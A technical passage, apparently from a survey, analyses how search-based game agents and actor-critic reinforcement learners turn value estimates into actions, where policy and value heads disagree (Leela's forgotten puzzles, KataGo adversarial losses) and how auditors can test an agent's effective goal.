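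If the agent always takes its most-visited action, its behaviour changes abruptly at about 252 simulations, when "left" overtakes "right" in visits. The agent walks to the wall with fewer simulations and goes for the coin with more. The weights are identical in both cases, but the behavioural objective differs, so a claim about this agent's goal has to include a search budget.

The example also shows that values and choices can disagree even when the readout is constitutive. At 100 simulations, the agent most often goes right although "left" has the higher Q-value, which is a choice mismatch. The values influence the visits, but not enough to outweigh the prior.

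These figures assume that both values are available from the start and stay fixed. In a real search, they change as the tree grows. Grill and colleagues note that when a search finds a promising line late, its Q-value rises at once, but the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. They also note that the Q-values at the root slightly underestimate what the agent's policy would achieve, because positions lower in the tree have had fewer simulations.

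To avoid the lag, Grill and colleagues built a variant of MuZero that computes $\bar\pi$ exactly and uses it for searching, acting and training. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the variant did much better than a scaled-down MuZero at 5 simulations per move, and the two performed comparably from about 24 simulations. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from giving the prior better training targets, while at 50 it came mostly from using $\bar\pi$ inside the search.

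In some newer designs, visit counts are a poor guide to what the agent prefers. Frankston and Howard's method distributes simulations according to the prior alone, so that the network can evaluate many positions at once, and its search from a single position is often more than 40 times faster than AlphaZero's. It then works back up the tree, computing $\bar\pi$ at every position from the values below. The visit counts therefore only reproduce the prior, and the program uses the values when it computes the final probabilities. An auditor used to AlphaZero could wrongly conclude from the counts that the value head has no effect.

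### Replacing one head at a time

In a thought experiment, Neumann and Gros expect that AlphaZero would play almost at random with a random value head, but only somewhat worse than usual if every move had the same prior. In their account, the value head is the main influence on the move, and the prior guides exploration early in the search. The exploration bonus tends to zero as the number of simulations grows.

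The argument is sound for long searches, and AlphaZero's match searches were very long. Silver and colleagues report that the program examined 80,000 chess positions per second and had one minute per move. That allows about 4.8 million positions per move, 6,000 times the number of simulations per move in training. In short searches, the prior can matter more than the values. In the corridor example, changing the prior had a larger effect than swapping the values at both 8 and 100 simulations.

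The result also depends on what replaces the value head. If all actions have the same value, the formula for $\bar\pi$ returns the prior exactly. An AlphaZero agent whose value head always outputs 0, the value of a draw, should therefore play roughly according to its prior, except where the search reaches the end of a game and finds a real result. This replacement shows how the agent plays without value estimates. A random function would instead create false differences between moves, which the search would follow, so it would show how much wrong estimates can mislead the agent. How much either replacement would affect a particular trained agent remains to be tested.

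### Actions that the search never tries

The search has no value estimate for an action until it tries that action. Schrittwieser and colleagues start the Q-value of every untried action at 0, which is a placeholder unrelated to what the network would estimate. In the corridor, "right" has a value of 0.45 and "left" starts at 0. If the values are not rescaled, the search visits "right" 36 times before the exploration bonus for "left" is large enough for it to try "left" on the 37th simulation. With a budget of 8 simulations, it never tries "left", which the value head would have estimated at 0.55.

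How soon the search tries an alternative depends partly on the estimated value of its first choice. If "right" had a value of −0.3, the search would try "left" on the third simulation. A placeholder of 0 makes the search narrower when the agent's value estimates are high and broader when they are low.

Training can preserve such a blind spot. An untried action gets no visits, so training lowers its prior probability, and the next search is even less likely to try it. AlphaZero counteracts this during training by mixing random noise into the priors at the root. Greedy Q-learning can neglect an underestimated action in the same way, but in a search-based agent the value head might already give the right estimate if the search tried the action.

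Even so, an agent can learn from searches that leave some actions untried. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move. The game has 8 possible actions, so each search left at least two without a value. The agent still learned an effective policy and improved rapidly, although networks trained with more simulations did much better. The researchers tested all these networks with 50 simulations per move, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would have played with only 6.

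### Auditing an agent that searches

Whether the value head is constitutive depends on the search budget. With one simulation, MuZero's choice depends only on the prior, but two simulations can be enough for the value head to matter. If the first simulation in the corridor gave "right" a value below −0.35, the second would go to "left". But if the value head affects the choice only in rare states at a small budget, its influence may be too weak to reveal much about the agent's goal. If the agent has a time limit instead of a fixed number of simulations, slower hardware can reduce the number it runs and so change its behaviour.

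The auditor also needs to know whether the search tried each action. If it did not try an action, the stored Q-value for that action is only a placeholder. The auditor can run the network on the position that follows to get a value estimate, which may help explain what the value head has learned. But the agent did not use that estimate when choosing, so the estimate cannot explain why the agent rejected the action.

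When an agent plays from its policy prior without search, its value head no longer affects which actions it chooses. The head still produces estimates, but like the critic in an ordinary actor-critic agent, it is used only in training. Its estimates also describe the results of playing with search, which the deployed agent no longer uses.

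## Measured disagreement between policy prior and value head

A tester can measure how often AlphaZero's policy head and value head favour different moves by using the value head to choose a move and comparing that move with the policy head's first choice.

### Testing one position

1. Use the rules of the game to work out the position $s_a$ that follows each legal move $a$.
2. Run the value head on each of these positions. The opponent moves next, so reverse the sign of the estimate. If a move ends the game, use the real result instead.
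3. Compare the move with the highest value and the move with the highest prior probability:

$$a_v = \arg\max_a\,[-v(s_a)], \qquad a_p = \arg\max_a\, p(a \mid s)$$

4. If they differ, run the search at the budget the agent uses in deployment and record which move it plays.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines conflicts between the policy prior and the value head in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that follows the AlphaZero design. Its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In one of the paper's positions, the player to move can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on c8.

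| Move | Prior | Win probability after the move | Loss probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen takes on a7 | 63.7% | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| queen takes on c8 | 28.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| any other move | at most 0.25% each | 0.0% | about 100% |

The policy prior assigns the highest probability to the capture on a7, but the value head evaluates that move as losing. Leela's search scores moves by win probability minus loss probability, which gives −0.99 for a7 and 1.00 for c8 after it has tried both captures. Further visits will go mostly to c8.

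The policy prior and value head can disagree even when training is going well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that if a player has the exact values of its own policy, choosing the move with the best value one step ahead gives a policy at least as good, and a better one unless the player is already optimal. Some disagreement is therefore expected while the prior is still improving. But a learned value head only approximates those values, so the error may lie in either head.

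### Small games with known answers

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The result of perfect play is known for all three games, so they could check the value head's estimates against it.

They measure disagreement by turning the values after each move into probabilities and computing how far the agent's policy $\pi_p$ diverges from them:

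$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

Here $v$ is the value for the player who has just moved. Grupen and colleagues call the divergence policy-value misalignment. They define $\pi_p$ from the search's visit counts, so it isn't the raw prior.

This measure can be well above zero even when the policy prior and the value head favour the same move. Values lie between −1 and 1, which limits how much probability $\pi_v$ can give to any one move. Suppose one of nine moves wins, the other eight lose, and the value head evaluates them all correctly. Then $\pi_v$ gives the winning move only 48%, and a policy that always plays it has a misalignment of 0.73. The measure can help compare training methods on the same positions, but it does not give the share of positions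 in which the policy prior and the value head favour different moves.

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the agent soon played optimally, but its value head still made large errors, sometimes confidently predicting a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In one position, the policy chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

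Grupen and colleagues also trained an agent from random starting positions, so it met every position many times. Its value estimates were very accurate, but its misalignment was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values do not guarantee agreement. The limit on the confidence of $\pi_v$ may also explain part of this result.

They then made two changes to training. With value-informed selection, the agent sometimes picks its move from $\pi_v$ instead of the search. Value-informed symmetric augmentation rotates or reflects a position, or swaps the players' pieces, and adds to the training data the version whose value estimate differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, the first change cut misalignment by more than half. The two together reduced the value head's average squared generalization error from 1.44 to 0.64, out of a maximum of 4.

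For the larger games, the researchers looked for difficult positions by making AlphaZero play its least favoured move in 100,000 games against itself. They kept the endgame positions where the squared value error exceeded 1.

| Game | Positions | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, both changes | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
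| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

These averages are weak evidence about ordinary play, because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero had made errors. A newly trained network might do somewhat better on them even without the changes. This is less of a concern in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero models had all made large errors on the chosen positions. The changes did not slow learning in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and they sped it up in Connect Four.

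Grupen and colleagues say that search masks the faults, since an agent can play optimally despite them. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) notes that if a change to the search improves an agent's win rate, the win rate alone doesn't show whether the network has learned a better policy or the search has corrected an unchanged network during play.

Using a single output for both policy and action values could prevent disagreement between them. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this design in 9×9 Go, and it performed much worse than separate heads.

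### Leela's forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues studied disagreement in Leela, a much stronger player whose network has 15 layers that feed both the policy head and the value head. They switched off the contributions of later layers to read out which move the policy would choose at each stage. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

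They took most of their selection criteria from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which found that Leela's network represents future moves internally. Each puzzle had to be hard enough that a weaker network gave the correct first move less than 5% probability. For forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy also had to give each later move of the solution more than 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and similar criteria gave 23,601 solved ones.

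These counts don't measure how often the policy forgets a solution, because the selection favours difficult positions. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the policy solved 88.6% without search. The study's figures imply that it had forgotten the solutions to roughly 450 of the puzzles it failed.

In 97.0% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher win probability to the position after the right move than to the position after the policy's choice. If Leela plays without search, these cases are choice mismatches. The comparison covers only two moves per puzzle, so it doesn't show that the right move had the highest value of all legal moves.

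The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the policy instead chooses a quiet move. The look-ahead information is still present in most cases. Sandmann and colleagues cut one attention link that carries information about the player's next move back to the first. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting this link removed the right move from first place in 29.9%. Cutting all the other links in the same attention head did so in only 9.8%.

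The researchers tested whether a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. Using measures of king safety and threats from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, they computed which direction in the network's activity made the policy favour safer moves, then pushed the activity the other way. The best setting, applied at the second-to-last layer, reduced the policy's emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats. It gained 519 puzzle solutions in the general set and lost 129. It also recovered 71.7% of forgotten puzzles outside that set. Pushing the activity in random directions had much less effect.

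The steering experiment supports the explanation that a bias towards safe play causes many of the failures. But the policy head alone chose the moves, so the experiment does not show how steering would affect the value head.

### Why the value head rates the puzzle position so low

The value head gives the forgotten puzzle positions themselves an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. This may seem to conflict with its high rating of the position after the right move, but a position's value depends on which move the player is likely to make. For a policy $\pi$, with all values from the same player's side,

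$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V_\pi(s_a)$$

Sandmann and colleagues used this equation to compare the direct estimate with the average over the policy's own moves.

| Average win probability | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| value head's estimate at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| average after the policy's possible moves | 23.0% | 70.4% |
| value head's estimate after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

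In the forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%. The win probability after that move is about 76%, so the move contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected win probability. All the other moves add about 10 points, for a total of 23.0%. The low rating therefore fits a player who will probably miss the winning move. The high rating applies only after the player has found it.

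The win probability implied by the policy's moves matches the value head's estimate on average, but the two can differ in a single position. In the queen sacrifice example, the policy's moves implied a win probability of about 29%, while the value head's direct estimate was 12.3%.

However, the value head learned from games played with search. Leela's training search would put 93.1% of its visits on the right move in these puzzles. If it played the right move that often, its win probability would be at least 70%. The 21.6% forecast is far too low for play with search, although it fits the policy without search.

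Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the value head could not learn from their results. The shared layers may also cause both heads to miss the same tactic. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What happens when Leela searches

With the search settings used in Leela's own training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. The policy head would therefore have learned to favour that move if these positions had occurred in training. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from how the network generalizes, not from what its training objective rewards.

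They also ran the engine with its normal playing settings, once with the usual prior and once with the prior from the second-to-last layer, using the same value head both times.

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved, usual prior | Forgotten puzzles solved, earlier layer's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
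| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

At a budget of 1, the engine plays the prior's first choice, so by definition the usual prior solves none of the forgotten puzzles. The choice of prior matters less in longer searches. On the solved puzzles, the usual prior does better at small budgets. The earlier layer's prior solves only 76.7% of them at a budget of 1, but 98.6% at a budget of 8. The last layer therefore makes some solutions harder to find but helps in other positions.

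### When search follows a wrong value

The training search did not favour the right move in 49 forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits.

The Go program KataGo makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that lures KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. More search helps but does not remove the weakness. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

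Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that networks retrained against such attacks, and one with a different architecture, still lost to newly trained opponents. They suggest that self-play training is a likely cause. Agreement between the prior, the value head and the search is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is correct.

In MuZero, the error may also lie in the learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the rewards this model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned, in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. This comparison tests the model's reward predictions, not the value head.

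The errors were close to zero over short sequences, but grew with length even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. A model can therefore underrate a good policy because the agent has not yet acted as that policy would.

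He and colleagues then replaced the prior with equal probabilities and the value head's estimates with the rewards from random continuations inside the model, so that the agents' search depended on the model alone. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. Restoring the learned prior helped, at least partly because it kept the search among actions whose results the model could predict more accurately.

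A disagreement in MuZero may thus arise because the model wrongly predicts the result of an unusual action. With a simulator, the tester can take the action and run the value head on the real next observation. If the resulting value is very different from the value of the model's predicted next state, the model is a likely source of the disagreement.

### Different goals or different errors?

None of these studies shows that the prior and the value head pursue different goals. In the board games, both heads learn from the same objective, which is winning.

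Leela's bias towards safe play seems better explained as a rule of thumb that usually helps it win, but fails in unusual positions, than as a desire for safety at the expense of winning. The moves it favours are often not safe. In the queen sacrifice example, the policy's choice had a 99.2% chance of losing. The policy also continues the winning attack once the first move has been played for it, although the researchers selected the puzzles partly because it does. Still, of the disagreements, this bias comes closest to a separate goal. It is systematic enough for one steering direction to correct many of the failures, so a reward for winning plus a bonus for safety might predict the policy's choices better than a reward for winning alone.

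With enough search, Leela nearly always plays the winning move in these puzzles, so its behavioural objective there is still to win. KataGo's losses also look like errors in predicting who will win. He and colleagues measured errors in predicted rewards, and these errors can also arise without a second goal.

Evidence for a separate goal would have to come from positions where the win is easy to find but conflicts with safe play. If the prior still favored the safe move there, poor look-ahead would explain it less convincingly. The forgotten puzzles cannot provide this test because they exclude checkmates in one move and are hard by design. In CoinRun, where the critic and the actor appeared to follow different proxies, researchers could separate the candidate goals by moving the coin. A comparable chess experiment would change the rules so that a usual advantage, such as having more pieces,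 no longer helps to win.

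## How a critic trains an actor, and which of its errors pass on

When an actor-critic agent acts without search, its critic can affect its behaviour only through the actor's past training. In A2C and PPO, the critic's estimates determine how strongly an update reinforces an action the agent took. In DDPG and SAC, the actor learns to output actions with high Q-values, so an error in the critic that could be harmless noise in A2C or PPO can become part of the actor's training objective.

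### A baseline does not change the average update

The critic's simplest job is to supply a baseline $b(s)$, which training subtracts from the observed return. In state $s$, this subtracts $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ from the update. On average over the policy's actions, that term is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

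The baseline factors out of the sum because it doesn't depend on the action, and the probabilities always sum to one. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 4 of the corridor, goes left or right with equal probability, and then walks right to the coin. Its return is 8.1 if it first goes right and 6.56 if it first goes left. The table shows how one update changes the log-odds of going right, before multiplication by the step size.

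| Critic's estimate for cell 4 | Update after "right" | Update after "left" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.05 | −3.28 | +0.385 |
| 7.33 (correct) | +0.385 | +0.385 | +0.385 |
| 100 | −45.95 | +46.72 | +0.385 |

The average update favours "right" by the same amount in every row. An estimate of 100 makes single updates more than a hundred times too large, but these errors cancel when the updates are averaged. So a critic that overvalues cells near the wall does not, on average, push the actor towards the wall if training uses it only as a baseline for full returns. The actor and critic in CoinRun could therefore have learned different proxies even though the critic helped to train the actor.

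Noise can still affect the result of a finite training run. With an estimate of −100 and a step size of 0.1, a single step left cuts the probability of "right" from 50% to 0.5%, and the agent may then go left for a long time. Its habit depends on which action it happened to try first, not on which one the critic rates higher. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the noise of the updates and the curvature of the loss do not fully explain how such agents learn. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that in natural policy gradient, a related method, a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

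PPO is also a partial exception to the proof. It ignores some updates that would move the policy too far, and the sign of the advantage determines which ones. A wrong baseline can change that sign and so bias the update.

### Bootstrapping lets errors in

Full returns are noisy, so PPO usually estimates advantages in a way that relies partly on the critic's later estimates. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analysed in the same paper, adds up the critic's one-step errors:

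$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on observed rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later estimates cancel and leave the observed return minus a baseline, $G_t - \hat v(S_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, as in the simplest actor-critic rule. In general, the critic's estimate for the state reached $k$ steps later has the weight

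$$\gamma^k \lambda^{k-1} (1-\lambda)$$

Suppose the critic is right about every cell of the corridor except cell 3, which it values at 10 instead of 7.29. The agent steps left from cell 4 and then walks right to the coin. The first two one-step errors are $0.9 \times 10 - 8.1 = 0.9$ and $0.9 \times 8.1 - 10 = -2.71$, and the rest are zero. The advantage of the step left is therefore

$$\lambda = 1: \quad 0.9 + 0.9 \times (-2.71) = -1.54 \qquad\qquad \lambda = 0: \quad 0.9$$

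With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage estimate is correct, and the update makes the step to the left less likely. With $\lambda = 0$ the update makes that step more likely, so the actor learns to walk away from the coin because of an error in the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the estimate is −1.42 and the error has little effect. The estimate changes sign at about $\lambda = 0.37$.

An error that is the same in every state shifts the advantages of all actions equally, so it does no such harm except at steps that end the episode. The critic also keeps learning, and the second one-step error lowers its estimate for cell 3. The actor is therefore likely to keep the wrong preference only if the critic's error persists or training stops early.

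Schulman and colleagues relate the method to potential shaping. Each $\delta_t$ is the reward shaped with the critic's estimate as the potential. The shaping terms cancel only at $\lambda = 1$, because a lower $\lambda$ discounts later terms more steeply. In their experiments, the best values of $\lambda$ were 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated walking biped. With $\lambda = 0$, the bias was too large for good performance.

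### How well critics predict returns

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested critics from PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated walking robots. On new data, the critics closely matched the kind of target used in training but missed the true values by about 50%. Those targets include the critic's own earlier estimates, so a critic can fit them well and still misestimate the true values.

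They also compared the learned critic with no baseline and with a nearly exact baseline fitted to five million steps. At the usual 2,000 or so steps per update, the learned critic reduced noise only a little, while the nearly exact baseline reduced it much more. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the learned critic. A critic can therefore be very useful in training even if its forecasts are poor. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, found that critics get stuck in local optima, and that searching slightly altered copies of a critic for a better fit led to policies with higher returns.

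A tester can estimate the true value of a language model's unfinished answer by having the model complete it many times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with 256 completions per step for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The share of the PPO critic's estimates that fell within 0.05 of the true value rose to only 65% by the end of training. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Explained variance, a standard check, would have missed these errors because the study's critics explained 70–90% of the variance in returns.

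Replacing the critic with the average result of nine completions let a smaller model match PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the critic's errors must have slowed the actor's learning.

Newer critics have similar problems. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, trained PPO critics while keeping the language model fixed. On new problems, the critics' average error was 0.161, hardly better than the 0.164 for the group average that GRPO uses as a baseline, which is a single number per problem. Each reference value came from only 20 completions, so sampling noise accounts for part of both errors.

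Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the critic's target at every token is the same final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average over all $T$ tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

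The second part penalizes any variation within the answer, even when it reflects real changes in the chance of success. With unlimited data and capacity, the true values would still give the lowest average loss, because different answers end differently. In practice, the estimates stayed nearly flat while the true values jumped. The same happened in a simple maze game and got worse as the maze grew. Training the critic on only three well-separated tokens per answer reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points in the answer, and improved the actor.

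Li and colleagues note that PPO critics do distinguish between good and bad answers, and *Privy to the Foil* (2026) supports this. Late in the reasoning, a PPO critic picked the more promising of two partial answers to the same problem 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a critic with access to extra information. A PPO critic's estimates may show whether a model is likely to solve a problem, but they are much less informative about which step is helping.

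*TPPO* points out that if the critic's estimate rises between two points where the true value falls, the advantages at those points are in the wrong order. But this analysis assumes $\lambda = 1$, so the baseline proof applies and the errors average out over many answers. These errors waste training data but do not give the actor a different goal.

### Actors that climb the Q-function

An actor of the DDPG type learns from the slope of the Q-function at its current action:

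$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s;\theta)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a = \pi(s;\theta)}\Big]$$

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains its actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for randomness. The actor's objective includes no observed returns, so rewards reach the actor only through the critic, and the critic's errors become part of that objective.

Suppose an action is a steering angle $a$ between −1 and 1, with a true value of $1 - (a - 0.2)^2$. The best angle is 0.2. If the critic's estimate is 100 too high at every angle, its slope is still correct and the actor still learns to steer at 0.2. But if the critic adds $0.5a$ to the true value, an error of at most 0.5, the actor learns to steer at 0.45. Once training has stopped, the actor keeps steering at 0.45 even if someone corrects the critic.

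As in Q-learning, an agent that still collects data can correct such an error, but one trained on a fixed dataset cannot. Lin and colleagues compared three such actors that started from the same weights. They marked the region containing about 95% of the actions of an actor trained purely by imitation. After training, 6.8% of the imitator's actions fell outside this region, compared with 16.8% for an actor trained to increase Q and 31.3% for one that imitated actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. The critics gave higher values to the actions outside the region, so the actors had moved towards actions with higher estimated values, though this doesn't prove that those actions were worse.

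### Local optima and methods without an actor

An actor that climbs Q can also miss the action the critic rates highest. If the Q-function has several peaks, the actor may stop at a low one because every small change to the action lowers the Q-value. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, found this in dexterous manipulation and in walking tasks with restricted movements. They trained several actors to propose actions and used the proposal with the highest Q-value. This found the best action more often. It also makes the readout constitutive, because the Q-values determine which proposal is used.

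Other methods drop the actor. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) introduces Q3C, a method whose Q-function is easy to maximize. For each state, Q3C generates a set of candidate actions and estimates a value for each. It computes the Q-value of any other action as a weighted average of these values, with nearby candidates counting for more. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so one of the candidates always has the highest Q-value, and the agent takes that action.

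The table compares Q3C with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, over ten training runs each. In the restricted tasks, some ranges of movement have no effect, which gives the Q-function several peaks.

| Task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | 3,698 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 | 4,358 |

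The pattern fits the idea that TD3's actor gets stuck on complicated Q-functions. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because each method also trained its own Q-function, and scores in the restricted tasks varied widely between runs.

An agent can also search for the best action each time it acts, as QT-Opt does. As *HOFLON* (2025) explains, a solver can find the exact maximum if the network is built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. Designers can add further objectives at this step, and an auditor has to examine those too.

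Removing the actor eliminates the mismatch between actor and critic but not the critic's own errors.

### Good values, weak actors

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied how much depends on turning values into a policy, a step known as policy extraction. They first trained Q-functions on fixed datasets without involving any actor, then derived policies from each in three ways:

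- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the actions in the data, giving more weight to those with higher estimated advantages.
- DDPG+BC climbs the Q-function, with a penalty for departing from the data.
- SfBC samples actions from an imitator and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

They did 15,488 training runs on eight environments, separately varying the amount of data used to learn the values and the policy. The table gives some of the average scores. Within each row, all three methods used the same kind of Q-function.

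| Task | Value-learning method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walking robot | implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| running robot | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| large maze | contrastive learning | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| manipulation from images | implicit Q-learning | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, and the method of extracting a policy from the values often mattered more than the method of learning them. One reason is that AWR gives every action in the data a positive weight, even a bad one, and can only produce actions that lie between those in the data. A poor score from an AWR agent is therefore weak evidence that its critic is poor.

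Park and colleagues also found that many actors were already about as accurate as they would get on situations like those in the data, but made errors in the new situations they reached when acting. One remedy is to adjust each action at deployment using the frozen Q-function:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment improved performance on many tasks without further training, so those critics contained useful information that the actors had failed to learn. With this one extra line of code, the critic's value estimates also help determine the agent's actions, instead of being used only during training.

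With critics trained by implicit Q-learning, the average success rate over 30 simulated tasks was 68.49% when the critic chose among an imitator's proposals, as in the method of Lin and colleagues, and 47.89% when the critic trained the actor. On the simulated puzzle, the imitator never succeeded alone. With the critic choosing among 16 proposals, the imitator reached 78.2% and the critic-trained actor 68.9%. Results for individual tasks were mixed, and in one maze task choosing among proposals lowered success from 29% to 11%. SfBC uses the same idea but usually did worse than DDPG+BC in the earlier study, which used different tasks, so neither method is best on every task.

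### Capacity, features and timing

Some actors cannot represent the actions their critics rate highest. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the critic rates both routes equally highly. An actor that can only output actions clustered around a single average, and that learns by weighted imitation, may settle on the middle and drive the robot into the obstacle, even if the critic correctly gives that action a low value.

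Actors and critics also need different features, because actors choose actions and critics predict returns. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if they share a network and the critic's loss dominates, the features may help predict returns but not improve the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate networks specialize in different kinds of information. The critic's updates still influenced the actor, leading it to collect data that helped the critic learn.

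The training rules themselves may favour different kinds of generalization. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in a table of values into patterns across states. If one step under the policy multiplies a pattern by $\mu$ on average, bootstrapping shrinks that part of the error in proportion to

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\mu)t}$$

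An error that is equal in all states has $\mu = 1$, and one that switches sign at every step has $\mu = -1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second shrinks about 200 times faster in a bootstrapped critic. The critic therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states long before the overall level, while training on full returns corrects both at the same rate. Lyle and colleagues found that updating a neural network for one state affected other states much less in value-based agents than in policy-gradient agents. They compared separate agents rather than the actor and critic of one agent, but the result suggests that an actor and a bootstrapped critic could react differently to an unfamiliar state.

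Finally, the critic may not match the actor when training ends. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that a critic needs more update steps than the actor, or larger ones, because the true values change quickly as the policy changes. A critic that lags behind the actor estimates the values of an earlier policy. In TD3, the actor can lag behind the critic instead, because it updates less often than the Q-function.

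A tester who can continue training can check for such delays. If the critic had fallen behind, training it further on fresh data with the actor frozen should shrink the forecast error. If the actor had fallen behind, training it further with the Q-function frozen should reduce the choice mismatch. If the mismatch remains, a local optimum or the actor's limited capacity is a more likely cause.

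## Testing whether an actor pursues what its critic values

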